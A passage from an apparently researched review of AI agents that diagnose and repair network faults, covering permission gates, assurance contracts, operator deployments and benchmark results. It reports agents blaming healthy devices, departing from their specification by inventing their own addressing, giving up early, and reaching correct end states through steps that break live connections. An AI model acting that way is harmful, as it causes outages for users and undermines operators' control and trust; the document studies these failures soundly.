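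When the rules exclude the best repair, asking the model for an alternative can produce a permitted repair that is more disruptive. The model could instead recommend calling an engineer, and the agent's instructions encourage this when it is uncertain, but a model that is confident about the cause may not do so.

### Tying authority to evidence

Most of Smith and Pai's checks concern the action. Bilal and colleagues also set requirements for the evidence behind it. They extend their autonomy ladder into an assurance contract, which specifies what has to be in place before an agent may work at a given rung. For rung *k* they write

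$$C_k = (T_k,\; R_k,\; G_k,\; U_k,\; B_k)$$

*T* and *G* are the tools and gates from the ladder. *R* is the evidence the agent must collect, *U* is the procedure for rollout, rollback and audit, and *B* is a set of budgets for cost, time and risk. An agent satisfies the contract if the record of its work contains all the evidence in *R* and shows that the agent stayed within *B*, passed a gate for every action it executed and followed *U*. An auditor can check this from the record, whichever model the agent used.

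| Part of the contract | For a closed-loop controller | Closest rule in Smith and Pai |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Continuous action within a narrow range | Action registry and allow list |
| Evidence | Continuous record, the condition that triggered the action, evidence of recovery | Log of the alarm, the model's answer, and the state before and after |
| Gates | Strict action limits and continuous monitoring | Guardrail layer |
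| Rollout, rollback and audit | Signed log, rollback record, scheduled audit of repeated actions | Automatic rollback, records kept for a year, annual review |
| Budgets | Limits on the frequency and risk of actions | Caps on actions and on queries to the model |

The two schemes differ most on evidence. Smith and Pai require the agent to record the model's reasoning for engineers to examine later, but they do not require the model to test its diagnosis before the agent acts. Under an assurance contract, an operator could require the agent to confirm that A is carrying traffic before it restarts the session with B, and the gate would block the restart if the record lacked that check. This would catch some invented causes that a list of permitted actions lets through.

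The contract is a proposal, and Bilal and colleagues do not suggest that anyone has implemented or validated every part. For instance, the risk budget requires the probability of a harmful change to stay below a threshold. Someone has to estimate that probability from realistic tests, with an independent judge of what counts as a violation, rather than rely on the model's own confidence.

The same survey found less operational evidence for systems closer to having write access. Only 28 of the 185 works in its evidence base evaluate a language model or agent on an operations task, and those include the 13 operational systems mentioned earlier. Six of the eight copilots and analysts, which only read data, have some evidence from production. Of the five planner–executors, which can propose or make limited changes, only one draws on an operational case. The other four ran in controlled settings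 such as test networks and isolated software environments.

None of the 13 studies tested the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. Some of the evidence on execution comes from outside network operations. Cao and colleagues, whom the survey cites, tested an agent on 150 Linux administration tasks in an isolated environment, and Sarda and colleagues had a system write and run repair scripts for faults in cloud software.

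Bilal and colleagues warn against drawing general rates from so few systems. They also note that some companies describe their internal systems only in engineering reports, or not at all, so secrecy may explain part of the gap. The gap is still a problem for supporters of bounded autonomy, because it concerns execution under limits, which is what they propose. When weighing sources, the survey treats standards and guidance as able to define an obligation but not to establish that it is effective. The same rule applies to the Smith and Pai draft.

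Malik (2026), who works at Microsoft Azure Networking, gives a more favourable account from production in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*. The paper describes a major cloud provider's system of agents, which diagnose faults, plan repairs, carry them out and check the results. Each agent has a restricted scope, and before an action runs, software estimates which services and customers it could affect. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the action and calls a person.

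According to Malik, the system resolves more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help, and repairs that took hours now take minutes. Fewer than 5% of its repairs were unnecessary, and none of those affected customers. These are good results if they hold up, but the paper does not give the number of incidents, list the categories or say how severe the faults were, and Malik belongs to the organisation whose work it describes. The system also covers only some types of incident. If the well-understood categories made up a third of all incidents, resolving 90% of them would remove 30% of the total from engineers' queues.

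### What narrow limits give up

Smith and Pai say that a language model's advantage over conventional scripts is its ability to analyse novel situations. Under their default rules, though, the agent can respond to any diagnosis with only a few standard actions. For example, it might correctly work out that a mistyped filter is blocking B's routes, but it cannot correct the filter, because filters are part of routing policy. It can restart the session, which will not help, or write a ticket that explains the fault.

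An advisory system can save engineers time by writing good tickets, just as an autonomous one can. Autonomy adds a further benefit only for faults that a standard action can fix, and operators could fix many of those with a conventional script. Malik compares repair times with those of human engineers, so his figures do not show how much of the improvement a script could have achieved.

The limits also exclude ordinary maintenance sequences. An engineer working on a busy link will usually move the traffic elsewhere, make the change and then move the traffic back. Smith and Pai prohibit any repair in which later steps depend on the outcome of earlier ones, because they do not think an agent can reliably predict how the steps interact or recover from a sequence that stops halfway. Their concern is reasonable, but the prohibition forces the agent to make abrupt changes that an engineer would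 phase in gradually.

The exclusions disproportionately affect cases where waiting for approval does the most harm, such as rerouting traffic around a failed backbone link. Rerouting requires changing link costs or routing policies. The draft sends cost changes to an engineer by default and bans policy changes outright. Yet it lets the agent act immediately on an idle session with B, where a ten-minute wait would have done almost no harm.

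Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues faced a similar trade-off in computer security. Their paper, *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), describes a model that reads security alerts and chooses from six types of action, such as blocking an internet address or disabling a user's account. They acknowledge that the short list favours containing a problem over fixing it. Installing a software patch or restoring an earlier configuration would need either a longer list or a person's approval.

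Operators can widen the limits as they gain confidence. Malik's system promotes an agent to a higher level of autonomy for a category of incident only after it has met targets for success, needless repairs, rollbacks and human overrides over a minimum period. It demotes the agent automatically if failures in that category rise. Measured performance is a better basis for granting authority than a general impression that the model is good. But the top level of Malik's scale allows agents to refine their own operating procedures, which is hard to reconcile with Smith and Pai's insistence that only people write the rules.

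Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, doubt that fixed permissions can ever fit the range of tasks an agent performs. They argue that permissions suited to a typical task are too narrow for unusual cases, which puts operators under pressure to grant more access than necessary, and that permissions broad enough for complex tasks are too broad for simple ones. The five work for Huawei, Cisco, China Mobile and Telefónica, and their paper is also an individual Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement. The options they describe include credentials that cover one task and expire soon afterwards, and a trust score that rises while an agent follows policy and drops quickly when it does not.

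They go further and claim that deterministic rules cannot reliably constrain an agent at all. This is too strong as a claim about which actions run, because a correctly built gate will stop every action that is not on its list, however unpredictable the model. Much of their criticism concerns filters on a model's input and output text, and they themselves say that the critical boundary is where an action reaches the live system, which is where Smith and Pai put their gate. Their criticism is stronger when applied to the consequences of actions that the gate allows.

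### Permitted actions that are wrong for the situation

In the security test, Koutidis and colleagues fed 54 alerts from three simulated attacks to a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters. For a password-guessing attack, the model made 36 proposals to block the attacker's address, all of them correct. When an intruder ran commands on a machine, the model chose the right action but the wrong target, and the software that checks targets would have rejected the proposal.

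The third attack misused a valid account, and the expected response was to disable that account. All four of the model's proposals were instead to block the address shown in the log, which the rules allowed. Koutidis and colleagues count this as a success for the list because the model stayed within a safe set of actions, but an intruder with a working account could return from another address. None of the proposals ran, since the system was waiting for manual approval, and four proposals from a small model are weak evidence of how often such mistakes occur. They do show that a closed list can work as designed while the model chooses a repair that doesn't solve the problem.

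A permitted action can also do direct harm. In the R1 example, suppose that B's link is out of service all day for planned work, which the engineers have told the agent to treat as normal. A stops sending some of its routes, the alarm is at the highest severity, and the model proposes restarting the session with A. Every answer on the checklist is the same as it was for B. The action is registered and allowed, it has one target and its risk is medium. But this restart cuts the whole company off from the internet until the session reopens and A has announced its routes again. If somebody at A has changed a setting that takes effect only when a session restarts, the session may not reopen, and the harm would no longer be limited to two minutes.

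The fixed label is the weakness here. Restarting a BGP session counts as medium risk whether the session is idle or is carrying everything. Bilal and colleagues suggest scoring the particular change instead:

$$\text{Risk}(\Delta) = \alpha\,\text{Blast}(\Delta) + \beta\,\text{Novelty}(\Delta) + \gamma\,(1 - \text{Coverage}(\Delta))$$

*Blast* estimates how much the change Δ could affect, *Novelty* measures how far it departs from changes known to be safe, and *Coverage* measures how thoroughly tests have exercised the parts it touches. The other Greek letters are weights the operator must choose. The first term is close to zero for the idle session with B, but it covers the whole company for the session with A on the day of the planned work, so under a sensible threshold that proposal would go to an engineer. Malik's system has a more direct safeguard. Before acting, it confirms that there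 is enough spare capacity to do without the target for a while.

Both methods make the gate check the state of the network as well as the type of action. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that change orders and issue refunds. Whether such an action is permissible can depend on the current state of the records, what the agent has already done and whether someone has authorised it, so a separate program checks each proposal against those facts. A network gate of this kind would block many of the bad restarts that a simple list allows. But Bilal and colleagues point out that even a sound gate guarantees only the properties it models, and that it can pass a harmful change if its data is outdated or incomplete. If a phone call to A went unrecorded, this gate would fail just as the simple one would.

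Checking proposals one at a time can also fail because, as Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues observe, a series of individually valid steps can add up to a harmful result. Smith and Pai reduce this danger by banning multi-step repairs and confining each agent to its own device, but that confinement also stops an agent from taking account of what other agents are doing. Suppose the company has a second office with its own router, R2, and each office can use the other's internet connection as a backup. Both connections develop faults that drop some packets. At about the same time, the agent on R1 switches off its faulty link to rely on R2, and the agent on R2 switches off its own to rely on R1. Both offices are now offline, although each agent has made only one permitted change to one interface on its own device.

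Johann Reindl and Guenter Klas of the mobile operators' alliance NGMN say in Fierce Network's *NGMN* that narrowly scoped roles and minimal permissions are essential once several agents work together in a live network. They also want each agent to have a provable identity, so that investigators can trace which agent did what. This would help the company find out afterwards why both offices lost their connection. Preventing the outage requires a program that has data on both routers before either agent acts. Malik's system checks whether other operations in progress could compound the effect of a new one, which an agent with data on only R1 cannot do.

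## The case for agents as first responders

Some engineers and operators want an AI agent to respond first to every alarm, repair what it can and call a person only when it gets stuck. They can still accept fixed limits on what the agent may do. The main difference from bounded autonomy, which gives the agent a list of tasks, is that the agent handles every fault first by default.

### Tane's argument

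*On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) makes a bold version of the case, though it is about software services rather than routers, and Tane has founded a company, polylane, on the idea. A monitoring system can page an on-call engineer at any hour, and Tane thinks companies designed this arrangement around a shortage of human attention. They set alarm thresholds high because a false alarm may wake somebody up, and they write runbooks (step-by-step repair instructions) so that whoever is on duty can do an expert's job. Tane argues that this shortage ends if an agent can read and reason about the measurements.

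In Tane's replacement, software runs thousands of lightweight checks and passes anything odd to an agent. The agent closes false alarms and records its reasoning. For a real fault, it investigates several possible causes in parallel. If it finds a repair, it either runs an automation or opens a pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague can accept or reject. Otherwise, it pages an engineer and hands over the evidence.

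After the one-minute drop in R1's session with A, the agent would confirm that A was back and close the alarm without involving an engineer. It could also watch for problems too minor to page anyone about, such as the light on the fibre to A getting slightly weaker each week.

This part of the argument is persuasive, but it only justifies giving the agent read access. If a read-only agent wrongly suspects a fault, it wastes a little computing time, whereas an agent that can also make changes may "repair" something that was working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator runs 10,000 checks a day, one in 1,000 raises a false alarm, and the agent acts on one false alarm in 20. The agent would make a needless change every two days on average, and more often if the operator lowered its thresholds as Tane recommends.

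Tane is less clear about which repairs an agent should make alone. He calls a diff (a concrete code change) the "only valid output" of an investigation, and says the engineer then approves or rejects it. That is advisory mode with a very well-prepared proposal. The automations would be closed loops, but he gives no rule for when to use each.

As a cautious first step, he suggests that a team give the agent read access and have it post its findings on the noisiest alarm before any engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often engineers reached a conclusion that the agent did not. This would reveal missed diagnoses, but not what the agent would do with permission to make changes. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, fears that an agent with that permission will make a hard incident worse before it calls anyone.

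### Delay, alarm volume and human error

Outages continue while engineers wake up, log in and work out what is wrong. Suppose the session with A fails on a working morning and the link to B fills up while the on-call engineer is on a train. She needs five minutes to get online, 15 to find the cause and one to make the change. At the earlier invented figure of 500 staff-minutes lost per minute, the total loss is 10,500 staff-minutes. If an agent has a diagnosis and a proposed change ready when she logs in, she might need only two minutes to read them instead of 15 to find the cause, which would reduce the loss to 4,000.

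Most of the possible saving therefore comes from briefing the engineer faster, which an advisory agent can do. Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives an example from software testing. An on-call engineer heard at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests were not running and asked Claude, the company's model, to investigate. Claude traced the problem to a setting that somebody had turned on that morning. Previously, the engineer would have expected to spend an hour investigating and fixing such a problem.

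With the error rates assumed earlier, approval prevents an average of 1,500 staff-minutes of harm per proposal, but the remaining eight-minute delay to good repairs loses about 3,800. The agent should therefore act alone in this outage, as long as its error rate is as low as assumed.

Supporters also argue that there are too many alarms for people to handle. Operators' equipment generates more alarms in a day than a control room can meaningfully read, according to Telecoms Tech News. If an alarm would otherwise go unread, a moderately reliable agent looks better than it would if an attentive engineer were available.

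Many of the faults are routine. LeadDev asks why a team should wait for a person to deal with a full disk or a memory leak when software can follow the runbook. Network faults are often repetitive too. The Philippine operator Globe counted 63,054 radio-network issues between January and October 2025, or about 200 a day, according to TM Forum's assessment of the company, the *ANLAV Report* (2025). External power failures made up 68% of them. In China Mobile Henan's *GB1059D IP Network Fault Management Questionnaire Evidence* (2025), about 89% of fault tickets concerned hardware, ports or optical equipment.

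But software can't repair every routine fault. An agent can't restore mains power or splice a cut fibre, and one repair that China Mobile Henan's system recommends is to remove a circuit board and put it back in. For these faults, the agent mainly helps by telling a technician where to go and what to bring.

The last argument is that people cause many outages themselves. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza, Xu and colleagues, 2018) examined seven years of incidents in Facebook's data-centre networks. Misconfigurations and software bugs together caused about a quarter of them, roughly twice the share caused by hardware faults. This is a good reason to distrust manual changes but a weaker one to let agents answer alarms. Engineers make many of their mistakes during planned work, as in some of the Google failures described earlier, and an agent that responds to alarms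 acts only after the mistake. Tane's answer is to have agents check every change before release for ways it could harm the live system. That could prevent some of these outages, and it again requires only read access.

### What operators have deployed

According to Telecoms Tech News, 81% of operators aim to reach TM Forum's Level 4 or above by 2030. TM Forum examines the evidence operators submit for validation. TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025) reports 35 new certificates for 21 operator networks in November 2025, although Fierce Network puts the number at 37. A year later, TM Forum awarded more than 35 others, according to TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026). TM Forum also scores systems below Level 4, so these totals may overstate how many reached that level.

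Several of the validated systems save energy or maintain data speeds. TDC NET in Denmark earned the scheme's first Level 4 validation in June 2025 for software that manages the energy use of radio cells. Ericsson, the supplier, says the software had been in production since May 2024. Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum* reports a saving of roughly 5% of the energy needed per gigabyte in the part of the network the software covered, or an estimated 800 megawatt-hours. *Telecom has reached Level 4 autonomy in live networks* (Kanukolanu, 2026) reports that Rakuten Mobile in Japan saves about 20% of its radio network's energy. Kanukolanu is head of sales at Rakuten Symphony, Rakuten Mobile's sister company.

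These results show that operators trust closed loops with live traffic. But saving energy is a different task from responding to an outage, and the savings don't measure how often the software made a harmful change.

Systems that manage throughput, the rate at which a network delivers data, come closer to first response. Ericsson (2025) reports a Level 4 validation for DNB, Malaysia's state-owned wholesale 5G operator, whose system predicts problems and adjusts the network to maintain performance. Fierce Network's *Here's how Malaysia's DNB got to Level 4 network autonomy* reports that the system had been running for two years and uses generative AI to find and resolve issues. Ericsson's *True Corporation achieves Level 4 Autonomy validation for 5G Service Assurance* (2025) describes a similar validation in Thailand. In Australia, NBN Co's validated system handles the weather-related degradation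 described earlier, on a fixed wireless network that covers 800,000 homes and businesses (Ericsson, 2026).

DNB has since gained a Level 4 validation for managing faults in its radio network, as TeleSemana's *DNB y Ericsson obtienen de TM Forum una validación de nivel 4* (2026) reports. Fault management is the task closest to an on-call engineer's job.

TM Forum's assessment of Globe helps show what such a score means. Globe gave its own fault management 3.41, which TM Forum's first review reduced to 3.23. If a cell fails, Globe's software adjusts neighbouring cells to cover the gap and checks that service has improved, with no person involved. For faults on the links between antennas and the equipment that processes their signals, the software proposes repairs and a person confirms the choice. TM Forum still gave Globe its top mark for execution on these faults because the software automatically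 sends technicians a work order with the exact location of a fibre cut, so "automatic execution" can include sending a person to do the repair.

A gap in China Mobile Henan's submission matters more for R1. The company claims the top mark for every type of fault in its IP network, including abnormal BGP sessions, but says it has no example of such routing faults because it had no tickets for them. An operator can therefore claim a perfect score for managing faults in an IP network without any evidence about the kind of fault in the R1 example.

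Other claims rest on companies' own assessments or announcements. GSMA's *Making autonomous networks real* (2026) reports a level of 3.4 for Vodafone's fault and incident management, from an assessment Vodafone did with the consultancy Capgemini. TelecomLead's *Telefonica advances AI-powered networks with 12 Level 4 autonomous network use cases* gives Telefónica's total of such use cases at the end of 2025. A Level 4 claim may not involve changes to a live network. Vivo, Telefónica's Brazilian company, reached Level 4 in planning its transmission network and claimed a 60% improvement in budget approval time, according to CCS Insight's *Practical AI-Powered Network Innovations at DTW Ignite 2025* (2025).

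| Operator | Job | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDC NET | Radio energy use | 4 | TM Forum validation |
| Rakuten Mobile | Radio energy use | 4 | TM Forum validation |
| DNB | Throughput; radio faults | 4 | TM Forum validations |
| True Corporation | Radio throughput | 4 | TM Forum validation |
| NBN Co | Fixed wireless throughput | 4 | TM Forum validation |
| Globe | Radio faults | 3.23 | TM Forum's first review |
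| Vodafone | Faults and incidents | 3.4 | Assessment with Capgemini |
| China Mobile Henan | IP network faults | 4 | Operator's submission to TM Forum |
| Telefónica | 12 use cases | 4 | Company announcement |

Asian operators dominate the public validated assessments, according to Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*. They also have the highest average score, 3.56, in a set of 45 assessments from 2024 to 2026, but operators scored themselves in that set.

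### What the surveys asked

In *Balancing trust and control to unlock AI-powered networking*, Nispel cites a survey in which 89% of "leaders" said they would let agents carry out certain narrowly defined network tasks unsupervised, but only 10% would accept fully autonomous decisions. Nispel is a technology chief at Extreme Networks, which sells network equipment, and the article does not identify the survey, its sponsor or its sample. The gap between the two answers is believable, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

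*The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* reports a survey of 1,000 IT professionals in several countries, which the research firm Omdia conducted for Cisco. *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role* (Desmond, 2026) links this willingness to unsustainable growth in alerts and network complexity. *ИИ-агенты помогают управлять все более сложными сетями* (Открытые системы, 2026) reports that 51% of the respondents already use AI tools for corrective decisions in real time. Cisco sells agents for managing networks, so it benefits from these answers.

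The 80% and the 10% need not conflict. Someone who would let an agent restart an idle session could accept "an autonomous role" for AI and still refuse fully autonomous decisions. The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) reports that in a survey by another vendor, the monitoring company Riverbed, 90% planned to pursue autonomous IT and 77% required human approval. Europa Press' *El 84% de las empresas esperan gestionar sus redes* (2026) reports that 84% of companies expect to manage their networks with AI agents within a year. They could do so and still have people approve every change.

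Taken together, the answers support bounded autonomy more than they support Tane's proposal. They also measure managers' confidence in the agent, which some managers may have formed without seeing it handle a bad outage.

### Automatic repair at Facebook

LeadDev cites Facebook's software for repairing servers, which has worked safely for years, as a precedent. The company's automatic repair of data-centre network devices is a closer one. Meza and colleagues report that in April 2018 it fixed 99.7% of the issues on rack switches, which connect a rack of servers to the rest of the network. It fixed 75% of the issues on core devices, which connect data centres to the company's backbone.

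The repairs were simple. In about half of them, the software turned an unresponsive port off and on again. In roughly another third, it restarted a service that had failed to back up a device's configuration. If a fan failed, the software collected the details and alerted a technician.

This record is strong evidence that software can respond first to common device faults, at least in a network with plenty of spare paths. It is of little use for predicting how well a language model would do the job, because Facebook's engineers had chosen the repair for each known fault in advance. The software did not have to work out an unfamiliar cause or choose between plausible repairs.

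A language model would add little on rack switches, where Facebook's fixed rules left only about one issue in 400 for people. The rules left one in four on core devices, so an agent would have more to do there, but a wrong change can affect far more traffic. An agent would be most useful on the faults that the rules could not fix, and the rules' success is not evidence that an agent would fix those faults safely.

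Some operators now combine the two methods. China Telecom Guangdong's *IP Network Fault Management Questionnaire* (2025), which gives the company's own system full marks, describes a language model that looks for the cause of a fault and drafts a repair plan. The system repairs a fault remotely without a person only if the fault matches a category eligible for automatic repair. It then runs the repair strategy for that category and checks measurements to confirm that service has returned. This prevents the model from inventing a repair on the spot, but a misdiagnosis could still put a fault in the wrong category and trigger a well-tested repair for a problem the network does not have.

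## How often agents misdiagnose faults or make wrong changes

An agent that repairs a network might report a fault that does not exist or blame the wrong cause for a real one. It might also send a command the router cannot interpret, or a valid command that does the wrong thing.

| Error | Example at R1 | What R1 does |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fault | Agent decides the link to B is broken because it carries almost no traffic | Nothing |
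| Wrong cause | Agent blames R1's processor for a drop that a damaged cable caused | Nothing |
| Invalid command | Agent uses another manufacturer's syntax | Rejects it |
| Valid but wrong command | Agent lowers the preference for B instead of A | Applies it |

R1 stops the invalid command but may not stop the whole change. If it applies each line as it arrives and the third of five is invalid, the first two are already in effect.

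### Faults reported on healthy networks

In *FaulT-Bench*, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle trouble tickets, including false ones. They wrote 200 tickets for eight emulated networks, which run real routing software on virtual devices. Eighty tickets accurately described a real fault. Another 24 named the wrong device for a real fault, and 24 gave the wrong cause. The remaining 72 reported a fault on a network that was working properly.

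Three agents each worked through all the tickets three times, for a total of 1,800 runs. The first was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Sonnet 4.6. The second, SADE, used the same model and added playbooks for common families of network fault. The third, ReAct, was a simple loop of reasoning and tool use built on GPT-5. Each agent had the same 22 diagnostic tools and at most 20 turns. Another language model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 1, mostly on whether it was right and partly on how well the agent explained it.

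When the ticket was accurate, the agents averaged between 0.91 and 0.94, so this part of the test is nearly solved. Misleading tickets about real faults made little difference. The agents averaged 0.96 when the ticket named the wrong device and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause. A real fault leaves evidence, such as a stopped program or a missing route, and the agents usually found it even when the ticket was misleading.

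The average fell to 0.82 on the healthy networks. SADE reported a fault in 24% of the runs it completed, ReAct in 16% and Claude Code in 11%. The agents usually disproved the symptom in the ticket but then kept searching until they found a harmless oddity to blame. SADE's playbooks, which help it locate real faults, also gave it more oddities to blame. Several of the researchers had built SADE, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its errors.

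The same thing could happen at R1. Suppose an employee reports that the internet is down when only her laptop has lost its Wi-Fi. The agent confirms that both sessions are up, sees that the link to B is nearly idle, and reports that link as the fault. If the agent only gives advice, an engineer who knows that B is the fallback closes the ticket, but an agent that acts on its own may start repairing a working link.

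The benchmark is a little unfair to the agents because some of its false tickets describe intermittent faults, such as a gateway that "drops out for a few seconds at random". On a real network, a healthy result now does not disprove such a report, since R1's session with A can drop for a minute and recover before anyone checks. An agent could reasonably keep the ticket open and keep monitoring, but naming a device to repair would still be a mistake.

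### Why vague tickets make it worse

Tseng and colleagues rewrote the 72 false tickets in five other styles and left the networks unchanged.

| Style of ticket | Blamed a healthy network (share of completed runs) | Gave no diagnosis (share of all runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original: technical, suspects a cause | 17% | 5% |
| Non-technical, certain of a wrong cause | 16% | 9% |
| Same, but unsure of the cause | 35% | 19% |
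| Unsure, with no addresses or device names | 47% | 22% |
| Apologetic, suggests no cause | 31% | 11% |
| Same, but demanding | 28% | 13% |

The agents handled a confident but wrong ticket about as well as the original. False diagnoses roughly doubled when the ticket's writer was unsure, and rose again when the ticket contained no addresses or device names.

This is probably because an agent can test a definite claim. If a ticket reports a faulty port, the agent can check the port, find that it works and stop investigating. A complaint that the internet keeps cutting out does not point to a particular test, so no single result ends the search.

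Claude Code had the fewest false diagnoses on the original tickets but was the most sensitive to wording. It diagnosed a fault in a healthy network in 7% of completed runs when the writer was certain, 51% when the writer was unsure and 74% when the ticket had no identifying details. It also ran out of turns in about half of all runs on tickets without identifying details. SADE's rate stayed between 20% and 34% across all wordings. An operator that compared the two only on well-written tickets would probably choose Claude Code, which might be the worse choice if its customers write unclear tickets.

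The researchers wrote all the tickets themselves because real ones are hard to obtain, so the exact percentages may not hold at a real helpdesk. These figures apply even less to an agent that responds only to monitoring alarms, which normally name a device and an interface. Smith and Pai's design starts from such an alarm, so a vague complaint alone would not trigger a repair.

### A month of tickets without approval

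This example assumes that an operator receives 1,000 tickets a month, 300 of which report faults that do not exist. It also assumes that an agent receives all the tickets, blames one device in each false diagnosis and repairs it without approval. FaulT-Bench does not measure how common false tickets are. At its error rates, adjusted for runs that ended without a diagnosis, the agent would make the following number of needless repairs a month.

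| Agent | If the 300 false tickets are like the originals | If they are unsure and have no identifying details |
|---|---|---|
| SADE | 71 | 94 |
| ReAct | 46 | 124 |
| Claude Code | 29 | 113 |

With ordinary tickets, SADE would needlessly repair more than two healthy devices a day, assuming 300 false tickets a month. Needless repairs fall in proportion to false tickets, so with 50 false tickets a month, SADE would make about 12 needless repairs a month.

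If each of the 700 real faults also leads to one proposed repair, between 4% and 9% of all proposals would target a healthy device, even with ordinary tickets. The earlier calculations for R1 assumed that 5% of proposals were wrong for any reason. That looks optimistic for an agent working from tickets like these, because the 5% also has to include proposals based on the wrong cause or containing the wrong command.

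Many needless repairs would be harmless, such as clearing a counter on a healthy router, but switching off one of the router's interfaces might disconnect an office. An engineer who rejected half of the false proposals would reduce SADE's 71 needless repairs to about 35.

### Finding the right cause

Agents' high scores on real faults in FaulT-Bench depend partly on help from the ticket. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested models without a user's report, running each model twice on 150 incidents in emulated networks. GPT-5 detected that something was wrong in 89% of cases, located the fault in 69% and identified the root cause in 55%. In larger networks, the agents detected faults about as well but had more trouble finding the location and cause.

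For less obvious faults, such as damaged packets or an overloaded server, GPT-5 often gave a vague diagnosis like "link unstable", which is close to the diagnosis in the R1 example. Moving traffic to B is a reasonable response to an unstable link, whatever the cause, but it would not help if the real problem were R1's processor.

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with newer models, by a group of mostly Huawei researchers. It used real telecom maintenance cases and replayed output recorded from several manufacturers' equipment. An answer counted as correct only if it named every fault, its location and its cause. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 48% of the 126 diagnosis tasks and Sonnet 5.5 on 35%. Human experts, who took 40 to 60 minutes per task, succeeded on 81%.

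The models did worse on routing faults. GPT-5.5 got 40% of them right, and the other three got none. All four models were better at naming the type of fault than at finding where it was. An engineer who receives a diagnosis with the right fault type but the wrong location can check the neighbouring devices, but an agent with permission to act might apply the repair to the wrong router.

Yan and colleagues also checked whether the agents had gathered the evidence that experts considered necessary. GPT-5.5 missed at least part of it in 47 of its 60 correct diagnoses. The measure credits only the exact commands on the experts' diagnostic route, so the model may sometimes have had other good evidence. But an operator that wants proof before each repair could not rely on these correct diagnoses.

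The human experts got about one diagnosis in five wrong, even with plenty of time and no outage in progress. An engineer approving a change at night could easily do worse.

### Wrong changes in configuration tests

In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents change routers when they know the intended result. They collected 96 kinds of task from manuals, tutorials and practice labs, and made five versions of each by changing details such as addresses and router names. The agents had up to 20 turns to enter commands on emulated routers running manufacturers' own software and read the replies. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved.

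The researchers ran each of four models on all 480 tasks twice, once with lengthy reasoning before acting and once without, for a total of 3,840 runs. A run counted as a success only if the network passed every test.

| Model | Passed without extended reasoning | Passed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85% | 74% |

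The two Qwen models are small enough to run on a company's own hardware, which may appeal to operators that don't want to send configurations to an outside service. Their pass rates are too low for either to change a router unsupervised. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much better but still failed about one task in seven in its best setting.

Liu, Xie and colleagues found four recurring patterns in the failed runs:

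- **Missing knowledge.** One agent had to combine several routes into one in RIP, an older routing protocol. It used a workaround from other protocols instead of RIP's own command, and disturbed other settings as well.
- **Unproductive hesitation.** Another agent checked its BGP sessions again and again, and never finished setting them up.
- **Giving up early.** After an error message, some agents submitted the task without having configured anything. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this in 8% of runs with extended reasoning and in none without it, which accounts for much of its lower score.
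- **Departing from the specification.** One agent replaced the addresses it had been given with a scheme of its own. The result was consistent in itself but did not match the task.

The last pattern is the most worrying for a live network. If an agent changed the address on R1's end of its link to B, R1 would accept the change, but the session would fail because B still expected the old address. By contrast, an agent that hesitates or gives up tends to leave the network as it was, unless it stops partway through a fix.

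The routers' error messages would not have revealed most of these failures. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the routers or the test environment rejected about 2% of actions whether extended reasoning was on or off, but the model failed 15% of tasks in one setting and 26% in the other. A low rate of rejected actions is therefore poor evidence that an agent's changes are right.

The pass rates may also overstate how many changes were safe. The tests checked for side effects only where the task explicitly prohibited them, so a configuration could pass while leaking routes to another network. However, the study did not include the leading American models, which might have done better. In Twabi, Ding and Kondo's *NetAgentBench* (2026), another set of configuration tests, four agents handled basic tasks but broke down on expert-level ones.

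### Correct results reached by unsafe steps

An agent can leave a network in exactly the right state and still cause an outage on the way there. Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *NetArena*, therefore scored the final result and the safety of each step separately. Let $s_t$ be the state of the network after the agent's action number *t*, $s^*$ the state the task asks for, and *C* the rules that must hold throughout. An agent that takes *T* actions is correct if

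$$s_T \equiv s^*$$

and safe if

$$s_t \models C \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, T$$

The second line means that the network satisfies the rules after every action, including the last.

For example, suppose an agent deletes R1's session with A and then enters it again with the same settings. The final configuration is correct, but if B is down, deleting the session cuts the office off from the internet.

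Zhou and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B on three kinds of task and found an average correctness of only 24%. Those models are now old, so the rate is mainly of historical interest, but the safety results remain more useful. Some agents made aggressive repairs that broke working connections, while others were so cautious that they left the fault alone. In one task, two agents looked about equally safe after 150 trials, but one was noticeably less safe after 2,000. An operator that tries an agent on a few dozen incidents could easily miss such a difference.

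An agent can make wrong changes during a run that ends successfully, as in one that Liu, Xie and colleagues published in full. The agent was adjusting routes among four routers, Aria, Brick, Core and Eason. It first typed a command in the wrong configuration mode, and Core rejected it. The agent corrected that mistake, then entered a valid command meant to stop Eason from reaching a certain destination. Core accepted the command, but it silently replaced an earlier setting on the same interface, removed Aria's route to the destination and left Eason's in place.

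The agent read the routing tables, found both problems, fixed them, and passed every test in 19 turns. Judged by the final state, the run was a complete success, but on a live network, people behind Aria would have lost access to the destination until the agent noticed.

### Damage to other services

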